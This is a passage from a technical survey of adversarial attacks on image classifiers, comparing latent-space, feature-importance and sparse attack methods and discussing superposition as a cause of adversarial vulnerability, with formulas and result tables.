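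The attack does not use importance scores within the chosen layer. It starts from a picture that the victim model misclassifies and takes gradient steps only to lower the distortion, meaning the distance to the original. If a step would restore the correct classification, a bisection search finds a shorter step that keeps the picture misclassified, so every intermediate picture is a successful attack.

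The table gives average results for targeted attacks on an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one picture into the other, so shifting an edge slightly adds little to the distance.

| Attack | L2 distance | Wasserstein distance | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's, on pixels | 10.07 | 2.76 | 58% |
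| Decoder layer, minimising L2 | 16.78 | 1.83 | 33% |
| Decoder layer, minimising Wasserstein distance | 24.01 | 0.12 | 25% |

The decoder attacks changed fewer pixels, although neither penalised this number. The decoder limits which changes are possible, and Čermák and Adam note that the perturbations concentrate around edges. But this restriction raised the L2 distance by 67% even when the attack minimised L2. Against a model trained to resist L2 attacks, the decoder attack that minimised L2 also had a larger Wasserstein distance than the pixel attack (5.60 versus 3.47).

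These results suggest that an attack does not need to score individual features if it minimises the distortion of the final image. The gradient of the distance already accounts for how much each activation changes the image, as the image loss does in HRFA. The choice of layer still matters, but Čermák and Adam compared layers only by eye and did not quantify its effect on distortion.

### Limits that follow each feature's distribution

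An attack that limits changes to internal features, without measuring the finished picture, needs a limit for each feature. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022) studied how to set these limits in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, using a classifier instead of an image generator. Their attack changes pixels by following gradients, but it limits how far the activations inside a reference classifier can move. The pictures were very noisy when every activation had the same limit, or a limit set at the same fraction of its range.

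Equal changes in activation can differ in visibility because activations have different ranges and, even for a single activation, the effect depends on the starting value. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a change of 0.5 matters much more when the activation starts at 1, a common value, than when it starts at 4, far out in the tail of the distribution.

They therefore set the limits in quantiles. Let C(y) be the share of training pictures for which the activation is at most y. With a quantile budget ε, the new value y′ must satisfy

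C⁻¹( max(C(y) − ε, 0) ) ≤ y′ ≤ C⁻¹( min(C(y) + ε, 1) )

Suppose an activation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 10%. An activation of 0 may then move between −0.25 and 0.25, and an activation of 1 between 0.65 and 1.57. An activation of 2 exceeds 97.7% of the values, so it may fall as low as 1.16 or rise without limit.

The limits work only at a suitable place in the network. Many classifiers use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Limits set after it would miss large changes among negative values, so Xu and colleagues set them just before it. The limited activations must also cover every path through the network. Limiting the main branch of a block but not the shortcut around it made the pictures look unnatural. The attack enforces the limits with a penalty that grows as an activation uses more of its allowed range.

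On a robust model, a light setting of this attack succeeded on 61% of pictures with an average L2 distance of 6.65. The basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start, succeeded on 58% with an L2 distance of 14.49, but its largest change to any pixel value was smaller, at 0.04 compared with 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Xu and colleagues also showed people an original and an attacked picture for five seconds and asked which looked unreal. With a stronger setting, the attack succeeded on 97% of pictures, and people mistook the attacked picture for the real one 36% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With changes limited to 2% of the pixel range, the basic iterative method fooled people about as often but succeeded on only 37% of pictures.

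The comparison with a pixel attack does not show how much of the difference comes from the quantile rule and how much from perturbing internal features. Equal limits produced noisy pictures, which is more direct evidence for the rule. This evidence supports weighting features by visibility (c in the four-feature example), but it does not support dropping features with a small effect. A quantile is also an indirect estimate of visibility, since it measures how unusual an activation is rather than how much the picture changes.

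### Attacks on Stable Diffusion's latent code

Stable Diffusion is a public image generator with two main parts: an autoencoder, and a second network that removes noise from the latent codes step by step, guided by a text description. DiffAttack, from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a different group from the one behind AIEF, uses both parts. (An attack on face recognition with the same name, *DiffAttack* (2026), trains small adapters inside the denoising network instead.)

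DiffAttack runs the denoising process backwards for 5 of its 20 steps, changes the resulting noisy code, and then denoises and decodes it. Its loss has three terms. The first raises the surrogate classifier's error. The second spreads the generator's attention evenly over the picture instead of concentrating it on the labelled object. The third keeps the generator's self-attention maps, which reflect the picture's layout, close to those of the original.

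None of these terms gives latent features individual weights. The largest improvement in image quality came from changing a global setting to go back 5 steps instead of 10, which lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 97.9 to 66.7. The remaining measures to preserve the image lowered it to 62.3.

The Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), from *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the denoising network. It encodes a picture x at 256 × 256 pixels and adjusts the entire latent code z to minimise

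−average of CE( f(t(Dec(z))), y ) + 10 · mean of max( 0, |Dec(z) − x| − 16/255 )

Dec is the decoder, f is the surrogate model, and y is the correct label. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The average is over four random transformations t, drawn anew at each step. Each one resizes the picture to between 224 and 288 pixels with a randomly chosen interpolation method and crops it near the centre with a shift of up to 8 pixels. An attack that works only at one exact size or position has little effect on this average, so the optimisation tends to produce changes that survive the preparation steps of other classifiers.

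The last term is a soft budget that penalizes only changes of more than 16 brightness levels. Shaar and colleagues did not clip the pixels to the budget, because clipping and re-encoding the image would not preserve the structure of the latent code.

The penalty is weak. If every pixel value exceeded the budget by another 16 levels, the penalty would be only 0.63. By comparison, lowering the probability of the correct class from 10% to 1% improves the first term by 2.3. The average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as the budget varied from 4 to 32 levels.

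The attack runs for 150 steps. After every tenth step, it blurs the accumulated change to the code with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, which averages each position with its neighbours and weakens fine detail.

### Higher transfer success, but not lower distortion

Shaar and colleagues built attacks on the surrogate model ResNet-50 and tested them on nine classifiers. The table includes P2FA and BFA, which attack the classifier's internal features. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 20·log₁₀(255/RMSD) for pixel values from 0 to 255, so it is higher when two pictures are more alike. The last column gives results from a test in which eight participants judged whether single pictures were original or modified.

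| Attack | Average success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 83.4% | 26.92 | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 | 11.5% |
| BFA | 82.7% | 26.88 | 0.759 | 0.271 | 111.2 | not tested |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 23.31 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 | 19.0% |

These averages include ResNet-50, which every attacker could inspect. Without it, LTA averages 88.7%, BFA 82.2%, P2FA 81.3% and DiffAttack 45.9%. LTA leads because of its results on vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. It fooled the four transformers on 86.5% of pictures on average, compared with 72.8% for BFA. P2FA did better than LTA on the four convolutional networks other than ResNet-50.

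An attack can therefore transfer well without feature weights, but LTA had the lowest PSNR and SSIM in the table. Its PSNR corresponds to an RMSD of about 20 brightness levels, compared with 11.5 for P2FA. If every pixel value had stayed within the budget of 16 levels, the PSNR could not have fallen below 24.05. Part of LTA's advantage may come from making larger changes.

Shaar and colleagues also tested the components separately, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

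| Version | Average success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding, no attack | 10.2% | 25.98 | 0.843 | 0.118 |
| Latent optimisation only | 96.8% | 19.87 | 0.614 | 0.369 |
| With pixel budget | 96.5% | 20.24 | 0.624 | 0.363 |
| With transformations | 98.1% | 19.31 | 0.589 | 0.387 |
| With smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 | 0.767 | 0.204 |
| With all three (LTA) | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.742 | 0.235 |

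Smoothing reduced distortion the most, but it lowered the success rate by 14.8 percentage points. It is a crude form of selection, since it removes fine detail from the change to the code whether or not that detail helps the attack. The version with smoothing alone had almost the same success rate as BFA. Its SSIM was slightly higher and its LPIPS clearly lower, but its PSNR was 3.9 lower.

The experiment does not test whether a learned or computed selection would do better than the fixed blur. It also does not compare the blur with shrinking the whole perturbation until the attack's success rate falls to the same level. Other recent work still selects by region. For example, *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) weights the perturbation with an attention mask to confine it to the salient parts of the image.

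### Distortion from reconstruction

The first row of the component table gives a baseline that was missing for AIEF, the error from encoding and decoding a picture without attacking it. The PSNR is 25.98, which corresponds to an RMSD of about 13 levels. If this error is unrelated to the change the attack makes, it accounts for about 42% of LTA's mean squared error.

Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, attacked the same kind of latent code and proposed a measure that separates the two sources. It takes the SSIM after encoding and decoding alone as the baseline and reports the relative drop below it:

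ΔS = (S_baseline − S_attack) / S_baseline

For LTA, this gives (0.843 − 0.742)/0.843, or 12%, although the SSIM between the attacked picture and the original is 26% below a perfect score. The 12% figure is more useful for judging which latent features to change. But a viewer sees the whole difference, and Zheng sets the baseline to 1 for pixel attacks, so comparing latent and pixel attacks on this measure leaves out the latent attack's reconstruction error.

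Reconstruction can also change what a picture shows. Zheng ran DiffAttack's public code on a photograph and found that it replaced a vegetable in the middle and removed a watermark from the background. Zheng attributed both changes to the denoising steps.

Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), which Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, avoids most of this error by decoding two codes and adding only their difference to the untouched original x₀:

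x = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

Here G is the decoder, z₀ the code of the original picture, and z the changed code. If z equals z₀, the result is exactly x₀. If the decoder blurs the same strand of hair in both decoded pictures, the blur cancels out. LTA could use the same step. If the errors are unrelated, as assumed earlier, this would raise its PSNR from 22.3 to about 24.7 for the same change to the code, though its success rate might also change.

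LGC is a black-box attack that uses only the victim model's predicted label. It starts from a code zᵦ on the decision boundary, adds random noise to it many times, and records which versions fool the model. Averaging the noise vectors, with the signs of the failed ones flipped, gives an estimate of the direction that leads most directly across the boundary. The attack then searches along a semicircle between z₀ and zᵦ for another boundary point. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to z₀ as zᵦ is, so the change to the code cannot grow.

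After 10,000 queries against ResNet-50, with any wrong class counting as success, LGC's pictures had an average SSIM of 0.997 and an L2 distance of 2.38. The best pixel attacks in the comparison reached 0.940 and 4.66. LGC's L2 distance corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.6 brightness levels, far below LTA's 20. But LGC can query the victim model and stop at its decision boundary, which a transfer attack such as LTA cannot do.

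Khine and colleagues also tested LGC without the subtraction and got blurred pictures with altered colours, but they reported no measurements for this comparison. On face identification, they compared LGC with Latent-HSJA, an earlier attack that outputs faces generated by StyleGAN2. After 10,000 queries, LGC had an LPIPS of 0.0029 and Latent-HSJA had 0.053. The two attacks also differ in their generators and search methods, so the subtraction may explain only part of the gap.

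Khine and colleagues also argue that LGC is efficient because differences between decoded pictures fill a space of up to 2k dimensions when the code has k numbers. Their theorem gives only an upper limit, and it covers the case where both codes vary. For a given picture, z₀ is fixed, so the possible differences are the decoder's outputs shifted by a constant, which adds no dimensions.

LGC does not rank or drop latent features. Its estimated direction assigns more change to the features that affect the decision most, but its search measures the size of the change in the latent code, which treats a unit change in any feature as equally visible. LGC may therefore distort the image more than necessary. Against a vision transformer, its average L2 distance after 10,000 queries was 3.10, compared with 1.71 for the best pixel attack, although its SSIM was slightly higher, at 0.996 against 0.993.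 Khine and colleagues did not test whether weighting the latent features by visibility would close the gap in L2 distance.

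## Scoring the internal features of the classifier

An attacker can also look for effective features inside the classifier instead of in an image generator. Several attacks score the activations of a middle layer by how much each one supports the correct class, then change the pixels to reduce the high-scoring activations. Most of these attacks aim to fool models the attacker cannot inspect while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, and do not try to lower distortion.

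In a large classifier, nobody knows which features an ideal attack would use, so the scores are hard to check. In some very small networks, researchers can calculate the best perturbation exactly, and it often changes features that belong to neither of the two classes involved.

### Averaging gradients over masked images

*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA). An earlier attack, NRDM, pushes the surrogate model's activations as far as possible from their original values, regardless of what each activation contributes. Wang and colleagues argued that this disturbs many features that only the surrogate uses. They wanted to target features that respond to the object in the picture, because they expected other classifiers to rely on those too.

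FIA has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the picture and black out random pixels in each, with a probability of 30% per pixel (10% for attacks on adversarially trained models).
2. Pass every copy through the surrogate model and compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each activation in a chosen middle layer.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and divide the result by its L2 norm. This gives each activation an importance score, Δ.
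4. Change the pixels of the original picture to minimise the sum of the activations, weighted by these scores.

In symbols, with f(x) for the activations of the chosen layer, l for the correct class's score and Mₙ for the nth random mask, the scores and the loss are

Δ = (1/C) · Σₙ ∂l/∂f, computed at x · Mₙ

L(x_adv) = Σ Δ · f(x_adv)

where C is the L2 norm and the last sum runs over all activations in the layer. An activation with a positive score supports the correct class, so the attack lowers it. It raises activations with negative scores.

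Averaging favours activations whose gradients stay the same from mask to mask. If one activation has a gradient of 1 on all 30 copies and another has a gradient of 1 or −1 at random, the first activation's gradients sum to 30, while the second's typically sum to about √30, or 5.5, in magnitude. The second activation therefore loses more than 80% of its weight relative to the first. Wang and colleagues expected gradients related to the object to stay consistent across masks, and gradients specific to the surrogate to vary and largely cancel out.

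The attack minimises L with the momentum iterative method, a variant of PGD that adds each new gradient to a running total and follows the sign of the total. It takes ten steps of 1.6 brightness levels and changes no pixel value by more than 16 levels.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA fooled Inception-v4 on 83.5% of 1,000 pictures, compared with 60.3% for NRDM and 41.6% for the momentum method applied directly to the surrogate's output. Wang and colleagues found that FIA beat earlier transfer attacks by an average of 9.5 percentage points on ordinary victim models and 12.8 on adversarially trained ones, across many pairs of models.

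The choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the scores. When Wang and colleagues switched the surrogate from Inception-v3 to the older VGG-16, the plain momentum method's success rate against Inception-v4 rose from 41.6% to 81.1%, almost as high as FIA's rate with Inception-v3. FIA with VGG-16 reached 95.6%.

Wang and colleagues also tested the loss without importance scores, with the gradient from the unmasked picture, and with the averaged gradient. The averaged version had the highest success rate in every case, by what they called a large margin. This supports averaging as a way to improve transfer, but it does not show that averaging works by finding the object. Their evidence for that explanation is a set of example images in which the averaged gradients look cleaner than the raw ones and concentrate more on the object.

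Masking half of the pixels sharply reduced the attack's success because it destroyed too much of the picture's structure. Attacks based on middle layers transferred best to other models. Wang and colleagues argue that early layers have not yet formed features of the object, and late layers are too specific to one model.

### Gradients along a path from black

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, objected that a gradient at or near the original picture can miss an important activation because of saturation. Suppose the correct class's score equals an activation y while y is below 1, and stays at 1 for any larger y. At y = 2 the gradient is zero, although the activation accounts for the whole score. The average gradient from y = 0 to y = 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 1, the activation's full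 contribution to the score.

Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) therefore averages gradients along a path from a black image to the picture. It uses 30 copies of the picture at increasing brightness. The score of activation j is approximately

Aⱼ ≈ (yⱼ − yⱼ′) · (average of ∂F/∂yⱼ over the 30 copies)

where F is the model's output for the correct class, yⱼ is the activation for the picture and yⱼ′ the activation for the black image.

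At every point on the path, the exact calculation multiplies how fast the activation changes by how fast the output changes with the activation. For a typical layer, this would take nearly a million gradient computations per point. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the two rates do not vary together, which lets NAA average them separately and compute only one gradient per point. The exact scores add up to the model's output, as do the Shapley values used in some other attacks, but the approximate scores may not if the assumption fails.

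NAA is closer to FIA than its derivation suggests. NAA computes the average gradients once, before the attack starts, and the activations for the black image are also constant. Minimising the sum of the scores is therefore the same as minimising the activations weighted by their average gradients, as FIA does. The main difference is that NAA darkens the copies and FIA masks them. Darkening keeps every detail, so destroying details that only the surrogate uses cannot be the only reason averaging helps.

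Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks under the same 16-level limit. The table averages their results over four surrogate models. FDA, another earlier attack, lowers activations above the average across channels and raises those below it.

| Attack | On the surrogate itself | On other ordinary models | On adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum method on the output | 99.6% | 46.3% | 20.1% |
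| NRDM | 89.0% | 63.9% | 20.4% |
| FDA | 87.1% | 64.6% | 21.3% |
| FIA | 95.4% | 78.4% | 44.2% |
| NAA | 96.5% | 81.4% | 54.8% |

The scores made a large difference only when the attack was transferred to other models. On the surrogate itself, the attack without them did best. NAA's advantage over FIA was about 3 points on ordinary models, but it appeared for all 12 pairs of surrogate and victim. On adversarially trained models, the advantage was more than 10 points.

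Zhang and colleagues also tried to concentrate the attack on the activations with the highest scores by applying a square or exponential function to the scores. Logarithms and square roots instead gave low scores more influence. Even for transfer, they found no benefit in concentrating the attack further, and the unmodified scores worked best. Weighting positive and negative scores equally also worked best.

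### A fixed direction and a fixed budget

FIA and NAA hold their scores constant while the picture changes, so all ten pixel steps are meant to move the activations in one direction, chosen at the start. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, identify this as the main weakness of earlier attacks on internal features, which they consider essentially equivalent to perturbing the features in a single step. To avoid this limit, P2FA moves the perturbation from pixel space into feature space. BFA (black-box feature attack) is another recent method that uses internal features to improve transfer.

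P2FA attacks the classifier's internal features, but participants in the test by Shaar and colleagues recognised most of its pictures as modified.

Better scores do not necessarily reduce distortion, because FIA and NAA use the scores to compute a gradient but then keep only its sign, as PGD does. The scores therefore influence which way each pixel moves, but the perturbation still includes pixels that contribute little.

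An attacker could still give up some of the higher success rate to use a smaller distortion limit. If FIA at 10 levels fooled as many models as NRDM at 16, its scores would have reduced distortion. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues hold the limit at 16 levels in their comparisons, so their results do not show how large this reduction would be.

### Classifiers trained on inner layers

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, used internal features for a different purpose. Their attack is white-box, and it tests how well defended models resist perturbations of a given size. (They call the activations "latent features", but these belong to the classifier and not to a generator's code.)

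LAFEAT first trains a small extra classifier on each inner layer of the victim model, without altering the model itself. This extra classifier averages each channel over the picture and combines the averages linearly into class scores. The attack then selects one inner layer and attacks its classifier together with the model's real output. It combines the two lists of class scores, z, as

z = β · z_out/σ_out + (1 − β) · z_in/σ_in

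where σ_out and σ_in are the margins at the output and at the inner classifier. Dividing by the margin prevents the gradient from becoming too small for the computer to represent when a model is very confident. The attacker tries several values of β on each picture. Once the inner classifier makes a mistake, the attack concentrates on the output alone, and it stops when the output is wrong too.

Yu and colleagues compared LAFEAT with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, on 24 defended models. Most tests allowed a change of 8 brightness levels. Every model was less accurate under LAFEAT than under AutoAttack, but the difference was usually only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and at most 2.3. For example, the accuracy of a well-known defence called TRADES was 53.08% under AutoAttack and 52.98% under LAFEAT.

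Some gaps between LAFEAT and ordinary PGD were much larger. A defence called neural level sets kept 79.8% accuracy under PGD but only 39.8% under LAFEAT. However, AutoAttack exposed this weakness without using internal features, lowering accuracy to 40.2%.

Yu and colleagues also tested all 16 combinations of four parts of the attack: the inner layer, the new loss, a schedule of shrinking steps, and separate attempts at every wrong class. Adding the inner layer always lowered accuracy more than adding any other part. This is good evidence that inner layers help to find adversarial examples within a given limit. The comparison doesn't show whether they reduce distortion, because it measures only how many pictures can be altered within that limit to fool the classifier. LAFEAT also selects a whole layer and does not rank the features within it for removal.

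### A network whose best perturbation is known

None of these experiments can check a feature's score against its true contribution. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) builds networks in which this is possible. In that paper, a feature is a property that a network represents as a direction in a layer's activation space. One activation can be part of many features.

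A network is in superposition when it represents more features than the layer has dimensions, in such a way that later layers can still approximately recover each feature. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other. ResNet-18, for example, computes the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations. If the layer's activations are h = Σaᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction (of length 1), then reading out feature j gives

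vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), with the sum over all i other than j

The sum is interference, which is what other features contribute to the reading of feature j. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features in combinations that ordinary inputs do not contain.

In Stevinson and colleagues' task, each number in the input is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They can therefore recompute the correct class after any change to the input, and they count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes while the correct class does not.

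The network has two linear steps. An encoder matrix W_e compresses the input x into m activations, h = W_e x, with m smaller than k. A decoder then scores each class c as w_c · h, where w_c is that class's vector. The trained networks answered correctly more than 95% of the time.

Suppose that an attacker wants to move an input from its correct class s to another class t. A perturbation δ changes the activations by W_e δ, so it changes the difference between the two scores by

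(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For a given L2 length, the product of two vectors is largest when they point in the same direction. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The best perturbation of length ε is therefore

δ = ε · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) / ‖W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)‖₂

It is proportional to the encoder's transpose times the difference between the two class vectors. This is the earlier rule for a linear model with equal costs, written in terms of the network's encoder and class vectors.

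Stevinson and colleagues then ran PGD with an L2 limit and measured the cosine similarity between its perturbations and the calculated ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Classes | Activations in the middle layer | PGD and best perturbation | Random direction and best perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
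| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

In a linear network, the cosine also measures efficiency, so a perturbation with a cosine of 0.92 changes the difference between the two scores 92% as much as the best perturbation of the same length. PGD therefore used most of its L2 budget effectively, and pruning could reduce the L2 norm only slightly without weakening the attack.

A close match is expected, because in a linear network W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the gradient of the score difference, and this version of PGD follows the gradient instead of its sign. The loss also depends on the other classes, which may explain why the match weakens as the number of classes grows. Two attacks that do not compute gradients matched less closely. With 90 classes, the cosine was 0.79 for one that estimates the gradient from small trial changes and 0.55 for one that searches at random.

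### Why unrelated features can be effective

The formula changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, including classes that are neither the correct one nor the attacker's choice. An arrangement of three classes that Stevinson and colleagues describe makes this easy to calculate. The middle layer has two activations, and the class directions are

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (1, −1)/√2

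The decoder reads each class along the same direction, so evidence for class 3 raises the score of class 1 and lowers the score of class 2. An input might have evidence of 0.9 for class 1, 1 for class 2 and none for class 3, which makes class 2 correct.

| Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.900 | 1.000 | −0.071 | 2 | 2 |
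| 0.9, 1, 0.1 | 0.971 | 0.929 | 0.029 | 1 | 2 |

The feature of an unrelated class makes an adversarial example possible here, because a small amount of evidence for class 3 makes the network choose class 1. Without that evidence, the difference between the first two scores equals the true difference in evidence, so an attacker could change the answer only by changing which class is correct.

The best perturbation from class 2 to class 1 is proportional to (1, −1, √2). The feature for class 3 changes the most and accounts for half of the squared distortion, so an importance score that kept only the features of the two competing classes would remove the most effective feature. If v₃ were (1, 1)/√2 instead, evidence for class 3 would raise both scores equally, and the best perturbation would not change it. A feature's effectiveness therefore depends on how the network arranges its features,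 and a person could not judge it from the feature's meaning.

The same example gives a rough test of FIA. In a linear network, masking does not affect the gradients, so FIA's loss is just the score of the correct class, apart from a constant factor. Following its gradient changes the evidence in proportion to (0, −1, 0.71). FIA would therefore find the unrelated feature but miss class 1, because its scores do not depend on which class the attack moves towards. Before FIA takes the sign of the gradient, its direction has 82% of the best possible effect per unit length, so it would need 22% more L2 distortion than the best perturbation.

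Stevinson and colleagues also removed the superposition by giving the middle layer as many activations as there were classes, and then found no successful adversarial example in 1,000 attempts. When they kept only one class direction at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's evidence unchanged.

The arrangement of features also determined whether attacks transferred between networks. The networks in this experiment had seven classes and two middle-layer activations. When the evidence for different classes varied independently in training, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the training data linked all the classes in a fixed circular pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. This suggests another reason why a score computed on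 one model can work on a second. The two models may share a pattern of interference, whether or not the features involved belong to the object in the picture.

### How far the result holds in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues repeated the analysis with vision transformers trained on small photographs, inserting a narrow layer of m activations before the final class scores. For each successful attack, they excluded the correct class and the network's new prediction. Across the remaining classes, they compared how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each class with how strongly that class's vector overlapped with w_t − w_s. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse.

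The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2 brightness levels.

| Activations in the narrow layer | Correlation with predicted interference | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

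The predicted pattern is clear when the layer is very narrow and almost disappears when it has one activation per class. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 activations to 0.34 with 100. Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend in ResNet-50 and in a third type of network, MLP-Mixer.

The high correlations are partly due to the narrow layer. In the first row, all ten class scores depend on only two activations, so a perturbation that moves those two roughly in the direction of w_t − w_s will automatically produce most of the predicted pattern in the other classes. With ten activations, an attack has many more ways to reach the same wrong answer.

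The last column shows the more serious limit. Accuracy under attack was almost the same for all four networks, although interference explained far less in the widest one. The attack removed 80% of the correct answers from the narrowest network and 85% from the widest. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not result from low capacity alone, since accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures rose with the width of the layer. But the figures also show that the wide network has another weakness that is just as easy to exploit. They accept this limit and conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

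Interference can also become important without an inserted layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But a transformer pretrained on millions of other images reached almost 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with class directions that were about equally spaced. Their order changed with the random start, so an attacker could not assume that another such model had the same arrangement.

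### Superposition and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the same idea in both directions. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 activations and reconstruct them. When features were active less often in the training data, the networks used more superposition and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust network they examined.

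Vulnerability depended on more than the amount of superposition. It dropped when the networks placed features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are safer than others, which is consistent with the three-class example.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so their evidence from ResNet-18 is less direct. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. At the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as a sign that robust models have less superposition, though they could not measure superposition directly.

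Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of these features were active. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average was 126 for clean pictures, 128 after the fast gradient sign method and 351 after PGD, which is 2.8 times the clean average. These counts come from their table of statistics. On 15 September 2025, they corrected their chart of this comparison because a plotting bug had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked pictures.

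A larger count does not show that all the additional features help the attack. Some may be side effects, and others may appear because the activations differ from those the autoencoder was trained on. Switching the features off one at a time and measuring the margin would separate these cases. Stevinson and colleagues ran a related check on a different vision transformer by replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. Of the attacked pictures that the model had always misclassified, 98% to 99% remained misclassified when the replacement was made at any of three earlier layers, and 89% when it was made at the last. The reconstructions therefore preserve most of what makes the attacks work, but the check does not identify which features are responsible.

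Gorton and Lewis's title refers to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). That paper argued that classifiers learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct class but that a tiny change can reverse. In their best-known experiment, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues perturbed pictures towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new model on them. The new model classified ordinary pictures correctly far more often than chance, so the perturbations must have contained information useful beyond the model under attack.

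That result conflicts with part of the reasoning behind FIA. Wang and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues for the claim that classifiers pick up imperceptible signals, and treat such signals as specific to one model. But if a new model can learn from them, at least some are shared between models, and an attack that suppresses them may lose features that would have transferred.

The superposition account is also compatible with the experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an adversarial perturbation activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target, and that a new model can learn from this mixture. The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the data, whereas for Stevinson and colleagues the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction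 overlaps with the directions the network uses to decide between the classes.

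## Adding pixels and then dropping the redundant ones: GreedyFool

Attacks on internal features usually change almost every pixel by a small amount. A sparse attack instead aims for a low L0, which means changing as few pixels as possible. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) changes more and more pixels until the picture fools the model, then undoes changes one at a time, checking that the attack still works. It also favours pixels where a change is hard to detect. When Dong and colleagues tested these parts separately, undoing changes made the perturbation smaller but hardly less detectable, while favouring hard-to-detect changes made it less detectable but larger.

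### A set that grows and a set that shrinks

Each of GreedyFool's stages has a forerunner. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which builds up a set of changed pixels two at a time. For every pair of pixels p and q, it computes

α = ∂Fₜ/∂xₚ + ∂Fₜ/∂x_q

β = Σ (∂Fⱼ/∂xₚ + ∂Fⱼ/∂x_q), with the sum over all classes j other than t

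where Fₜ is the network's output for the target class. If both pixels become brighter, α is the rate at which the target's output rises and β is the rate for all the other classes together. JSMA considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β. It takes the pair with the largest −αβ, sets both pixels to full brightness, and repeats the calculation on the new picture.

Single pixels rarely meet both conditions. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a rate of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, so it fails the second condition. Another has rates of −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Adding their rates gives an α of 4.5 and a β of −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions, with a score of 26.55.

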